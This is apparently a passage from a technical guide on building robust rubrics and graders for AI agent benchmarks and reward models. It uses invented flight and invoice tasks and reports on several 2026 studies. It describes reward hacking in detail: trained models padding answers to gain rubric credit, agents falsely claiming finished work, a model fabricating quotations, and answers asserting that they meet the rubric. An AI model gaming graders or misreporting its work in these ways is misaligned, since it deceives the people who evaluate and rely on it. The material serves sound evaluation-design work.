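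GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the honest answers, and the researchers found its objections reasonable. Two answers left out something the certificate required, and the third attributed a figure to the wrong source. An honest answer in such a test is a kind of reference solution, so it needs to be checked as carefully as any other.

Human checking offers some support for the original checker, Opus 5. One person who had not seen its verdicts agreed with it on 38 of 40 answers. But that person had helped to create the benchmark, and the 40 answers were not the ones on which the three checkers disagreed. The comparison between rubric writers may be more reliable than the absolute rates, since the same checker judged all the writers, but the researchers have not tested whether another checker would rank the writers in the same order.

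### Judge error and missing criteria

When a bad answer gets a high score, the judge may have credited a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may lack a criterion that would have exposed the problem. A better judge can correct only the first of these. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two causes by training models with rubric scores as the reward and then grading the models' answers in other ways.

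Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In some runs the reward came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and in others from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, later graded the same answers with the same rubrics. In an earlier comparison on medical answers, the weak judge had matched the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

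To see what the model was learning, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. They then calculated the share of this new credit that the panel rejected:

E = Σ(w_k · n_k · r_k) / Σ(w_k · n_k)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, n_k is 1 if the credit is new, and r_k is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If ten criteria of equal weight are newly credited and the panel unanimously rejects four, E is 0.4. E is a conservative measure of the judge's errors because it counts only unanimous rejections.

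With the weak judge, E rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the newly awarded credit was unearned. With the stronger judge, E stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better judge greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Share | Example from the flight task |
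|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | the message must give the new time and the fee, and gives only the time |
| The judge treats something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | the message must say that the old ticket is void, and says only that there is a new one |
| The judge matches the topic but not the exact requirement | 29.4% | the message must give the departure time, and gives the boarding time |

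The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same and changed little during training. Designers can therefore test a judge with near misses of each kind and expect the results to be relevant even if they later change the judge. For the criterion about the time and the fee, they would write one message with both, one with only the time and one with only the fee, and only the first should pass. Asking the judge to quote the text that meets a criterion may also expose some claims that are only implied.

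To look for missing criteria, the researchers asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against those from the original model, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

The trained model's answers had become more complete but worse in other ways. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding faults. A model could therefore gain points by adding material even if some of it was wrong or irrelevant. Penalty weights could correct this imbalance, but it is hard to list every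 way an answer can be misleading.

The panel's overall rating of the medical answers fell by 0.95 points when the stronger judge supplied the reward, compared with 2.26 points when the weak judge did. But even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly could not take off points for a fault that no criterion mentions.

The panel can misjudge quality, with or without a rubric, because its members may share preferences, such as a dislike of long answers. Each training set-up was also run only once. Results were more favourable on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions with criteria written by doctors. On that test, the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. But about three quarters of the weight in those criteria also goes to things an answer should contain, so the same padding may raise scores on HealthBench.

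Designers can use the same two comparisons on a single suspicious answer. They regrade it with stronger judges that have the rubric, and ask judges without the rubric to compare it with an honest answer:

| Stronger judges with the rubric | Judges without the rubric | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| reject a criterion that the original judge credited | prefer the honest answer | judge error |
| agree that the answer meets every criterion | prefer the honest answer | a missing or mistaken criterion |
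| agree that the answer meets every criterion | do not prefer the honest answer | no fault found, and the answer may be good |

The ivermectin rubric belongs in the middle row. The judge was right that the answer met the criterion, but the criterion required a claim that the evidence didn't support. The designer would have to remove or rewrite that criterion. Replacing the judge would not help, and adding another criterion would still leave the dishonest answer with unearned credit.

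## Tracing a wrong score to a criterion or a leak

Regrading a single answer can show why it scored too high. But a rubric may have dozens of criteria, and designers can't tell from a total score which to examine first. They can find out by putting the verdicts in a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each test agent.

### Reading the criterion-by-agent table

Each cell contains the grader's verdict, 1 for met or 0 for unmet, so three test agents can produce eight patterns. The examples below are possible criteria for the flight task, with the adversarial agent that announces a change it never made:

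| Reference | Null | Adversarial | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the criterion works | the booking shows the Friday flight |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | it pays for nothing | the account shows no wrong charge |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | an agent can game it | the message gives the new departure time |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | it is broken or impossible to meet | the account shows a charge of 50 euros, when the fee is 40 |
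| 0 | 1 | 1 | it is inverted and punishes the work | the account balance is unchanged, when a fee is due |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | it is inverted and rewards the pretence | the message is friendly, when the reference script sends only bare facts |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | it punishes any action | the agent sends no unnecessary messages, when the grader counts the confirmation as one |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | it catches a false or harmful act, but also pays for doing nothing | the agent makes no false statement |

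The designer still has to look at the runs, because a suspicious pattern can occur without an error. In the third row, the adversarial agent did look up the departure time, so the verdict is correct, but it is unclear whether that information deserves credit when the booking has not changed. A criterion with the pattern 1, 1, 1 may be there to prevent harm. The designer can test it by adding an agent that causes that harm, such as one that charges every customer twice, and checking that this agent gets a 0.

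Even a row of 1, 0, 0 shows only that the criterion withstood one exploit, so each new exploit needs its own column. If a judge grades the criterion, the cell can hold the average of several gradings. An average of 0.6 would then show that the judge is inconsistent, which might not be apparent from a single grading.

### An invented example with 20 invoices

In an invented example, a company gives an agent a folder of 20 invoices, three of which are duplicates. The agent has to write a report that names the duplicates, leave the valid invoices unchanged, and tell the manager. A judge decides whether the report is clear, and programs grade the other four criteria.

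The reference agent is a script that names the right three invoices. The null agent stops at once. The adversarial agent writes a tidy report that lists all 20 invoices as suspected duplicates without comparing any of them, then tells the manager that the report is ready.

| Criterion | Weight | Reference | Null | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report exists | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The report names the duplicates | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
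| No valid invoice has changed | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The report is clear (judged) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The manager has been told | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **20** | **100** |

The adversarial agent beats the reference agent, so the margin is −20. None of the five criteria has the pattern 1, 0, 0.

The most serious fault is in the criterion for naming the duplicates, which carries 40% of the weight. The program searches the report for the three duplicates' invoice numbers but doesn't penalize wrongly listed invoices. The adversarial report therefore satisfies the criterion by listing all 20 invoices as duplicates, although only 3 of them (15%) are.

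The null agent's 20 points all come from the criterion about valid invoices, which an untouched folder meets. The grader correctly records that nothing has changed. Whether those points are a fault depends on what the designers want to measure, as with the customer whose ticket could not be changed.

The adversarial agent also wrote a report and contacted the manager, so the grader scored those two criteria correctly. Together, the criteria give 20 points for producing a file and a message, regardless of their content.

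The clarity criterion is harder to trace, because the reference agent may have deserved to fail. Suppose its report is just three invoice numbers on separate lines. The designer can have the judge grade the saved report again to see whether the verdict is stable. If it is, the designer can put the three correct numbers into the adversarial report's layout and submit that. If the new version passes, the reference agent's report was probably too bare, and the reference solution needs work. If it fails, the judge may be rewarding the longer list, and the designer should look at the judge's prompt. Either way, a clear report of false accusations can still earn the 20 points.

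### Removing criteria one at a time

To see which criteria put the adversarial agent ahead, the designer can leave out one criterion at a time and recalculate the scores. Each score is again a percentage of the remaining weight:

| Criterion removed | Reference | Null | Adversarial | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | −20 |
| A report exists | 78 | 22 | 100 | −22 |
| The report names the duplicates | 67 | 33 | 100 | −33 |
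| No valid invoice has changed | 75 | 0 | 100 | −25 |
| The report is clear | 100 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| The manager has been told | 78 | 22 | 100 | −22 |

Only the clarity criterion matters to the order. Without it the two agents tie, and no single removal puts the reference agent ahead. The reason is clear from the formula for the margin. Write r_k and a_k for the reference and adversarial agents' verdicts on criterion k. Then

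M = Σ w_k · (r_k − a_k) / Σ w_k

A criterion adds nothing to this fraction's numerator if both agents get the same verdict on it. Clarity contributes −20 and the other four criteria contribute 0.

This test would mislead a designer who used nothing else. Removing the criterion about duplicates makes the margin worse, although that criterion has the most serious fault. Removal finds criteria that create a wrong order but not those that should have prevented it. For these, the designer can change the adversarial agent's verdict to 0 on one criterion at a time and leave the reference agent at 80:

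| Verdict changed to 0 | Adversarial agent's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A report exists | 90 | −10 |
| The report names the duplicates | 60 | 20 |
| No valid invoice has changed | 80 | 0 |
| The report is clear | 80 | 0 |
| The manager has been told | 90 | −10 |

The reference agent would score higher only if the verdict on the duplicates were correct. The two tests therefore point to different criteria, and the designer needs to examine both criteria.

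Removing one criterion at a time can miss two inverted criteria if either alone is enough to put the adversarial agent ahead. The designer should then try removing criteria in pairs. If the rubric has a gate or scores all-or-nothing, the criteria's contributions don't simply add up, and the designer has to apply the full scoring rule after each removal.

### A vendor's account of three inverted criteria

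A real case resembles the clarity criterion. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, by Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues, describes faults that the company Centific found in its own products. Centific sells and audits simulated workplaces for training and testing agents. The account is the vendor's own and gives summary figures without the underlying runs.

In one task, an agent had to check pricing sheets against contracts and report the problems. The reference agent made 75 tool calls. Another test agent made none and wrote one paragraph claiming that it had done and verified everything. It got full marks on four criteria, and the reference agent got zero on three of those. One of the three was whether an internal handoff went to the right place. The second agent was adversarial rather than null because it claimed work it had not done, although the article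 describes it as an agent that "did nothing".

According to Mukherji and colleagues, this happened because the grader read the final answer and decided whether the work sounded complete. That explains why the adversarial agent passed, but not why the reference agent failed, since an honest report can sound complete too. Another fault the article describes may help explain that failure. Centific's judges saw only the first 600 characters of an answer, which could cut off a long honest report and leave a short false one intact. Some scores changed when the company raised the limit to 2,000. The article doesn't connect the two faults, but a designer who saw this pattern could test the idea by regrading both saved answers in full.

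The adversarial agent outscored the reference agent on 13 of 16 tasks and won 14 criteria, all judged from the agent's prose. When faulty criteria share a feature like this, the designer should look for a common cause before rewriting each one separately.

Low totals can also hide a fault. On another task, an agent that made random tool calls scored only 0.232 overall but got a perfect 1.00 on a judged criterion with a weight of 0.9. Only a table with a row for that criterion would have shown the unearned credit.

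Some of Centific's environment faults would make every agent fail. One employee appeared under different names in different programs, so no agent could link the records and complete the task. Any criterion that depended on the link would have had the pattern 0, 0, 0. To distinguish such faults from bad work, the company runs 44 automated checks on the environment before running any test agents. If the environment is faulty, the company records that the test could not run instead of scoring it zero.

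The table can't reveal that a task is unrealistic. A reviewer who knew the job told Centific that sales staff look for new customers in a different program from the one in its task. The same reviewer found that an agent could fully meet the highest-weighted criterion by doing nothing. Running a null agent would have revealed the flaw in the criterion, but not that the task used the wrong program.

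### Ordering more than three agents

Many measures have no pass mark, so a table of ones and zeros doesn't suit them. Designers can instead write several scripted agents, predict how each measure should rank them, and check the predictions. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) did this in *SciResearch-Eval* before running any models on their benchmark of scientific judgement.

In each of their tasks, an agent heats a plate of unknown material and estimates its thermal properties with the help of a simulator. The simulator may be too coarse or leave out some of the physics, such as heat lost through the sides of the plate. The agent reports each property as a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. If l and u are the ends of the range and y is the true value, all as base-10 logarithms, the score is

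IS = (u − l) + 40 · max(0, l − y) + 40 · max(0, y − u)

The score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both measured in log10 units, and lower is better. If the true value is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, while a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

The reference agent knows the true model. The others include a careful script that follows sensible rules, a naive one that fits everything and trusts the result, and several that take a particular shortcut. Some of the checks were:

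| Measure | Agents, from best to worst as predicted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the reported ranges (lower is better) | reference, careful, naive | 0.009, 0.018, 1.54 |
| Deciding whether the simulator is adequate | reference and careful, naive | 1, 1, 0.745 |
| Finding the source of a bad fit | reference and careful, naive | 1, 1, 0.553 |
| Deciding when to stop measuring | reference, careful, naive | 1, 0.944, 0.278 |
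| Choosing a useful experiment | careful, random | 1, 0.11 |
| Picking the right simulator from several | compares them all, keeps the first that fits | 1.00, 0.83 |

Every check passed, but the gaps between agents differ greatly across measures. The naive agent scores more than 80 times worse than the careful one on the reported ranges. However, it correctly judges whether the simulator is adequate 74.5% of the time, so a model's score of 75% on that measure would be almost no evidence of skill. The agent that keeps the first simulator that fits still picks the right one 83% of the time. Ranking the agents in the correct order is therefore a minimum requirement, and designers should publish the scores so that readers can see how much room each measure leaves for improvement.

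One check passed although neither agent did well. On tasks with both a coarse simulator and missing physics, a "humble" agent that allows for errors in the simulator had to beat one that corrects only the coarseness. The humble agent's ranges contained the true value 47% of the time, compared with 0% for the other agent. Well-calibrated 95% ranges would contain it about 95% of the time.

Weston and colleagues also split the results by type of task. One scripted agent, which attributes every bad fit to a coarse simulator, was right on all the tasks where that was the cause and on none of the tasks with missing physics. If the test set had contained only coarse-simulator tasks, the agent would have received full marks for giving the same answer every time.

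A faulty measure turned up outside these checks. To count how often models named the missing physics, the researchers first searched the models' conclusions for keywords, which counted any mention of an effect as a diagnosis. They later replaced the search with two judges and counted a diagnosis only if both accepted it. The search had credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a diagnosis in 36% of runs, while the judges credited it in 3%. Overall, only 64% of the conclusions that the search credited were diagnoses by the judges' standard. This measure was not part of any benchmark score, and the published list of checks on scripted agents doesn't include it. An agent that mentioned every possible effect would probably have exposed the fault.

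### Planting defects in a grader

Designers also need to know whether their checks would detect a faulty grader. Chen tested this by planting seven kinds of defect in graders and running eight checks on each.

Three of the checks are his known-answer controls. The grader must pass the reference solution, accept a harmless spelling variation in a required answer, and fail both an idle run and a false-claim run, which states the right answers without doing the work. The other five test the grading process. Grading must not change the environment, and grading the same run twice must give the same verdict. The order in which runs are graded must not matter. If grading crashes, the grader must restore the environment and report the error. After a run ends, the environment must stay as the agent left it.

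Chen wrote three versions of each defect and planted them in three graders: τ-bench's retail and airline graders and one for a synthetic domain. That made 63 cases. In six of them, his tests could not tell the altered grader from the original, which left 57:

| Planted defect | Cases | Caught | Did a reference, idle or false-claim run expose any of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader changes the database and never restores it | 9 | 9 | yes |
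| It restores the database only if grading succeeds | 9 | 9 | yes |
| It fails to restore the record of actions | 9 | 9 | no |
| Earlier runs affect the verdict | 9 | 9 | no |
| It always passes the agent | 9 | 6 | yes |
| It ignores the database | 7 | 7 | yes |
| It rejects harmless differences in the answer | 5 | 5 | no |

The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted defects and raised no false alarms on a repaired grader. All three misses were the same defect, planted in different graders, which hid the grader's own errors. The check for errors then had none to examine and recorded "not applicable". A designer who treated that result as a pass would have missed the defect.

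The last column matters most to anyone who relies on the criterion-by-agent table. Three of the seven kinds of defect, which account for 23 of the 57 cases, never showed up in the verdicts on a reference, idle or false-claim run. Only changing the order of grading exposed the influence of earlier runs. Designers should therefore fill in the table twice, with the agents in a different order each time, and grade each finished run twice. Neither step requires new model runs.

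The idle and false-claim runs were still needed, because they caught 15 cases that no other check caught. The reference run caught nothing that the other checks missed. But these figures come from defects that Chen designed himself, and two of his three graders use the same scoring code. He tried to apply the checks to a second, independent benchmark but failed because he could not rebuild the reference solution's final state from its logs.

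A fault outside the criteria can change both scores and rankings. When Chen corrected his own τ-bench results for such a fault, the success rates of the four models fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and the apparent leader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, dropped to third place. Chen also checked the replay on which he based the correction. It reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly and gave the original verdict on all 137 runs that the fault could not have affected.

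### Searching for a leak

An adversarial agent can also get a 1 on a sound criterion if it found the answer somewhere. The table may not reveal this, because a reference script follows fixed steps and a null agent does nothing, so neither uses the leak. An adversarial agent exposes it only if it happens to look in the right place. Designers therefore need to search for leaks directly:

1. Collect everything that the agent can see, including the full prompt, tool descriptions, files, error messages and replies from simulated users.
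2. Search it for the expected answers, any wording the grader requires, and the grader's tolerances.
3. Read each hit in context and decide whether it gives the answer away.
4. Close any channel that does.
5. Rerun the test agents and every model that had access to the leak.

Most hits may be harmless, so the number of hits is a poor measure of how much has leaked. In the invoice example, the invoice numbers of the three duplicates must appear in the folder because the agent has to find them there. A leftover test file that lists only those three numbers would be a leak. Short answers also produce hits by chance. If a set of files contains 4,500 two-digit numbers, spread evenly over the 90 possible values, a search for any one value will find about 50.

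A search for leaks has to cover more than the task's data. Centific removed identifying details from its simulated workplaces but later found a company name in a tool's documentation, which the agent also reads. Weston and colleagues scan their public task files for clues to the fault hidden in the simulator. They also give the tasks uninformative names and the same neutral statement, so that neither can reveal the fault.

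Keeping the test data out of the agent's environment makes a leak less likely. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build agents for businesses. A model first works with development data, and the benchmark then runs the finished agent on new data in an environment of the same design. In the slide-making task, the test examples stay on the host machine, and the model's environment never has access to them. The development and test sets of customer calls have different identifiers, and neither set is based on the other.

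Even when the development and test data are separate, answers can leak through the simulated customer, who knows the success criteria and reveals requirements when the models ask. In an invoice-checking task, the development data has no examples of several kinds of fault, so the model has to learn about them from the customer. The customer can properly give a rule about which invoices to flag, but giving the verdict on a particular test invoice would be a leak. Someone has to read the conversations to check which kind of answer the customer gave.

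Searching the environment also can't reveal answers that a model learned elsewhere. In another task that Srivastava and colleagues use, 30 of the 50 questions and their answers come from CRMArena, a public benchmark, so a model could have seen them in training. Other leaks appear only in transcripts of real runs.

### A prompt that contained the answers

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) reports a leak in its own benchmark, in which agents look up technical values in the datasheets of electronic components. The main test had 25 values, such as a sensor's supply voltage. A late code review showed that the prompt gave away the answers in two ways.

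The program that wrote the prompt had copied in the whole record for each question, including the correct value, the page and passage where it appeared, the text the answer had to contain, and the grader's tolerance. The record also had a description written by a person, and most of these descriptions gave the answer in other words. Deleting only the answer field would have left those descriptions in the prompt.

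Ye and Lin replaced the copying with a list of permitted fields, so that a new field stays out of the prompt unless someone adds it to the list. They rewrote the descriptions and changed one question whose stated conditions included the same number as its answer. They made both versions of the test prepare the prompt with the same code, added 12 automated tests to catch the leak if it returned, and then reran everything.

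Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 found all 25 values in each of three later runs, so they didn't need the leak to get full marks. But before the repair, nobody could have told from a perfect score whether a model had read the datasheet.

To check for remaining leaks, a tester can take away the source and see whether agents still answer correctly. Ye and Lin did this, though their aim was to test a program that looks for suspicious runs. In 100 runs with the same two models, the tools returned either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. The models answered in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six came from the wrong datasheet and two from memory. If the prompt had still contained the answers, the models would probably have answered correctly in some runs.

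An agent can also give a right answer without doing the work. During development, a model from the Qwen family gave correct values without opening any datasheet, because an output-format setting had disabled its tools. It made up the passages it claimed to quote. The grader compared only the values, so the runs passed. Ye and Lin discovered the problem in the tool-call log. The correct values could have come from the model's memory or, if the runs were before the repair, from the prompt.

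Rerunning the models did not remove all the effects of the leak, because Ye and Lin had chosen the questions, the required text and some pass thresholds while the prompt was still leaking. Any threshold they had set because the models kept passing it would still be wrong after the repair. They went through the project's history to see which decisions came before the repair.

They then asked a second person to work out the required answers from the datasheets without seeing the existing answers or any results. This person's numbers matched for 21 of the 25 questions, and two questions were left unanswered. Of the other two answers, one was the same quantity in a different unit, and Ye and Lin attribute the other to a copying error. The comparison therefore showed no sign that the leak had distorted the required answers, but it could not show whether the leak had influenced the choice of questions.

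Even this check had a small leak. The second person's instructions used "1.7" as an example of how to write a number, and 1.7 was part of one of the required answers. An earlier version had given away four answers. Ye and Lin corrected it before the work began, but noticed the remaining example only while preparing to publish the benchmark.

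## Designing criteria and weights so that correct work outscores exploits

Even after designers close leaks and correct individual criteria, an exploit can score as high as correct work or higher, because the score also depends on the weights and on the rule for combining verdicts. Designers should aim for correct work to outscore every known exploit, and should decide in advance by how much.

### The margin condition

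For any one exploit, the margin depends on two totals. Let F be the total weight of the criteria that the reference agent meets and the exploit misses. This is the weight that the exploit forgoes. Let L be the total weight of the criteria that the exploit meets and the reference agent misses. If W is the total weight of the rubric, the margin is

M = (F − L) / W

For the margin to be at least δ, the weights must satisfy

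F ≥ L + δW

When the reference agent meets every criterion, L is 0, and each known exploit must miss criteria that carry at least a share δ of the weight. In the flight example, the agent that announces a change it never made loses 8 of the 10 points, so the margin is 0.8.

A criterion that both agents meet increases the total weight, W, but not the points the exploiting agent loses, F, so it shrinks the margin. Suppose another agent charges the fee and reports the new time but never moves the booking. It loses 5 of the 10 points, so the margin is 0.5. If the designers then add six easy criteria worth 2 points each, such as greeting the customer by name, W rises to 22. The agent now scores 17/22, or 0.77, and the margin falls to 0.23.

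Raising the weight of the booking would help against this agent, but the same weights have to work against every exploit. Suppose a rubric has n criteria and, for each criterion, there is an exploit that misses only that one. The criteria's shares of the weight add up to 1, so at least one exploit forgoes at most 1/n of the total weight. With ten criteria, no choice of weights can guarantee a margin above 0.1. If an exploit meets every criterion, as the report listing all 20 invoices did, F is 0 and no weights give a positive margin.

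The required margin should allow for grading errors. If a judged criterion carries 15% of the weight, one wrong verdict on it can eliminate a margin of 0.15. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, use a margin (δ) of 0.20 in a system that writes tasks and rubrics for training a model. An attacker reads each rubric and writes an answer that scores well but is as useless as possible, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The system sends the rubric for repair unless the honest answer leads by at least δ. This is stricter than *ImpossibleRubrics*, where any lead is enough. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics were exploitable. The honest answer must also score between 0.15 and 0.92, which rules out rubrics that are almost impossible or too easy.

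### How easy criteria make up for a missed essential one

In a weighted sum, an agent can miss the one criterion that matters and recover the points from easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this compensation in models trained to answer medical questions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with a weighted sum of judged criteria as its reward. Its coverage score, based on HealthBench's criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness score, based on separate criteria by physicians for whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

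When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers also found the incentive without training a model, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how much the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the roughly 1-point change from rephrasing an answer. Adding an unjustified high-risk test did not lower it at all. Designers can make the same kinds of edits to a reference solution to see which ones their rubric rewards.

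### Gates and all-or-nothing groups

A gate makes other credit depend on an essential criterion, so points earned elsewhere can't make up for failing it. In the business tasks by Rana and Ivanov, an agent that breaks any explicit constraint keeps at most the 25 points for constraints. It loses the 60 points for how close its plan is to optimal and the 15 for linking new records to the orders they serve. Any exploit that breaks a constraint therefore scores at least 75 points below the reference agent. A few structural violations reduce the whole score to zero.

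The gate also hides differences between agents. In 15,000 runs, the tested models met every constraint only 25.9% of the time, so about three quarters of the runs were capped at 25 points. Many of the capped plans may have been good except for one mistake.

Groups of criteria are useful when no single criterion is essential. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria if all of them hold, and otherwise earns nothing. Each group also has a failure clause describing something that cancels its credit, such as advice that delays urgent care.

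In the flight example, the designers could put the booking and the fee in one group worth 8 points. The agent that moves the booking but forgets the fee would then score 0.2 instead of 0.7. This widens the margin, but the agent would get the same score as one that only pretended to change the flight.

The researchers trained the same model with several versions of the medical reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
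|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One group containing everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The overall score and a version that gave partial credit within each group (36.3) worked about as well as the strict groups, so strictness doesn't seem to be the reason. In all three versions, no criterion earns a fixed number of points by itself. With all the criteria in one group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets used for training, which left the model little to learn from. An evaluation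 with such a rubric would have similar trouble ranking agents.

All the trained models remained well below the untrained one on appropriateness. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material can raise the score, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800 even with the rewritten groups. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to missing criteria. These results show that the rule for combining criteria can account for part of the decline, but missing criteria could explain some of the rest. On science questions, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria matters too.

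Stricter rules also magnify false fails. Take an invented rubric with ten criteria, one of them essential, and a grader that wrongly fails correct work on each criterion 5% of the time, independently. The table gives the average score of correct work, and the scores of two exploits when the grader makes no mistakes:

| Rule | Exploit that misses only the essential criterion | Exploit that misses only another criterion | Correct work, on average |
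|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Weight of 9 on the essential criterion, 1 on the others | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gate on the essential criterion | 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Two groups of five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All ten must hold | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

If the designers know which criterion is essential and can grade it reliably, a gate is the protection that takes the fewest points from correct work. Groups protect every criterion, but correct work loses more points. In practice, grading errors are rarely independent, and a mistaken programmed check may reject the same correct solution every time. Designers should therefore collect several different correct solutions before they make a rule stricter.

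### Penalties for wrong content

Gates and groups only affect what the rubric mentions. An answer can meet every criterion and still contain errors, so designers may want to penalize bad content more heavily. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical questions by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without using a rubric.

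With the usual weighted sum, the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Raising the weights of criteria about things to avoid increased this to just 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, one for factual correctness and one against unnecessary content, increased it from 3.1% to 4.3%.

A heavier penalty covers only the errors that the rubric's author foresaw. In the flight example, a large penalty for giving the wrong departure time wouldn't lower the score of a message that gives the right time but falsely promises a refund. A single general criterion for correctness isn't much better in a long rubric, since an agent can make up the lost points on other criteria.

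Ryu and colleagues had more success when they graded everything in the answer. Their method splits an answer into units of about one sentence. A grader decides which sentences help to meet which criteria, and sentences that repeat the same point share the credit for it. It also checks each sentence for factual errors. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall C is the usual weighted share of criteria met. In the simplest version, the reward is their harmonic mean:

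F₁ = 2PC / (P + C)

If an answer meets 80% of the rubric by weight (recall) and six of its ten sentences are necessary and correct (precision), its F₁ score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 0.69. Adding ten sentences of padding would halve the precision and lower F₁ to 0.44, but a weighted sum of the criteria would stay at 0.8.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Preferred to the untrained model (%) | Length (characters) |
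|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The harmonic mean lowered recall by about three points. A version with somewhat more weight on recall avoided that loss, reaching 35.8% recall and 49.0% precision.

This method may wrongly penalise useful content that the rubric doesn't mention. A sentence warning the customer that her train connection no longer works would count as unnecessary if no criterion covered it. Grading models also struggle to judge which sentences are necessary. When the researchers asked the grading model directly, its verdicts correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three leading models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. They therefore developed the credit-sharing method. In a test on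 40 answers, removing the 40% of sentences it ranked least necessary hardly reduced recall. But recall measures only what the rubric covers, so this test couldn't detect the loss of other useful content.

### Quoted evidence for judged criteria

A judge may also give credit for an answer's claims about itself. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on science questions was asked for a derivation in physics. Its answer claimed to provide one, to be at least 7,000 words long, and to meet the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

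The researchers flagged answers with such claims by searching for typical phrases. They then had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. On 4,096 answers from the model that made these claims, the average score changed as follows:

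| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Regrading with the new instructions | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

About 96% of the drop came before the quotations were checked. The new instructions combined a warning about empty claims with the demand for quotations, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the judge stricter.

The average score of a second model, which rarely made such claims, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the judge regraded only the 1.7% of that model's answers that contained a suspicious phrase, so the small drop doesn't show that the stricter grading spares honest answers. The regraded answers must have lost about 0.3 each on average, though some may have deserved it. To measure false fails, designers would have to regrade a sample of ordinary correct answers with the strict instructions.

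Some criteria, such as a polite tone or a logical order, apply to the whole answer, so the judge has no single passage to quote. The stricter prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for another judge, GPT-4o-mini, allows for this. The prompt also requires quotations to match the answer exactly, so a correct answer could lose credit if the judge changes a word when quoting it.

A quotation proves only that the answer contains a statement, so claims about actions still need to be verified with evidence from the environment.

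### Outcomes that the agent can't simply declare

A grader can calculate results from records instead of accepting the agent's figures. Most of Rana and Ivanov's tasks require the agent to spend as little as possible on new supplies. Their grader uses the final database to calculate how close the agent's plan comes to the proven optimum, so reporting a low total in a message earns no credit.

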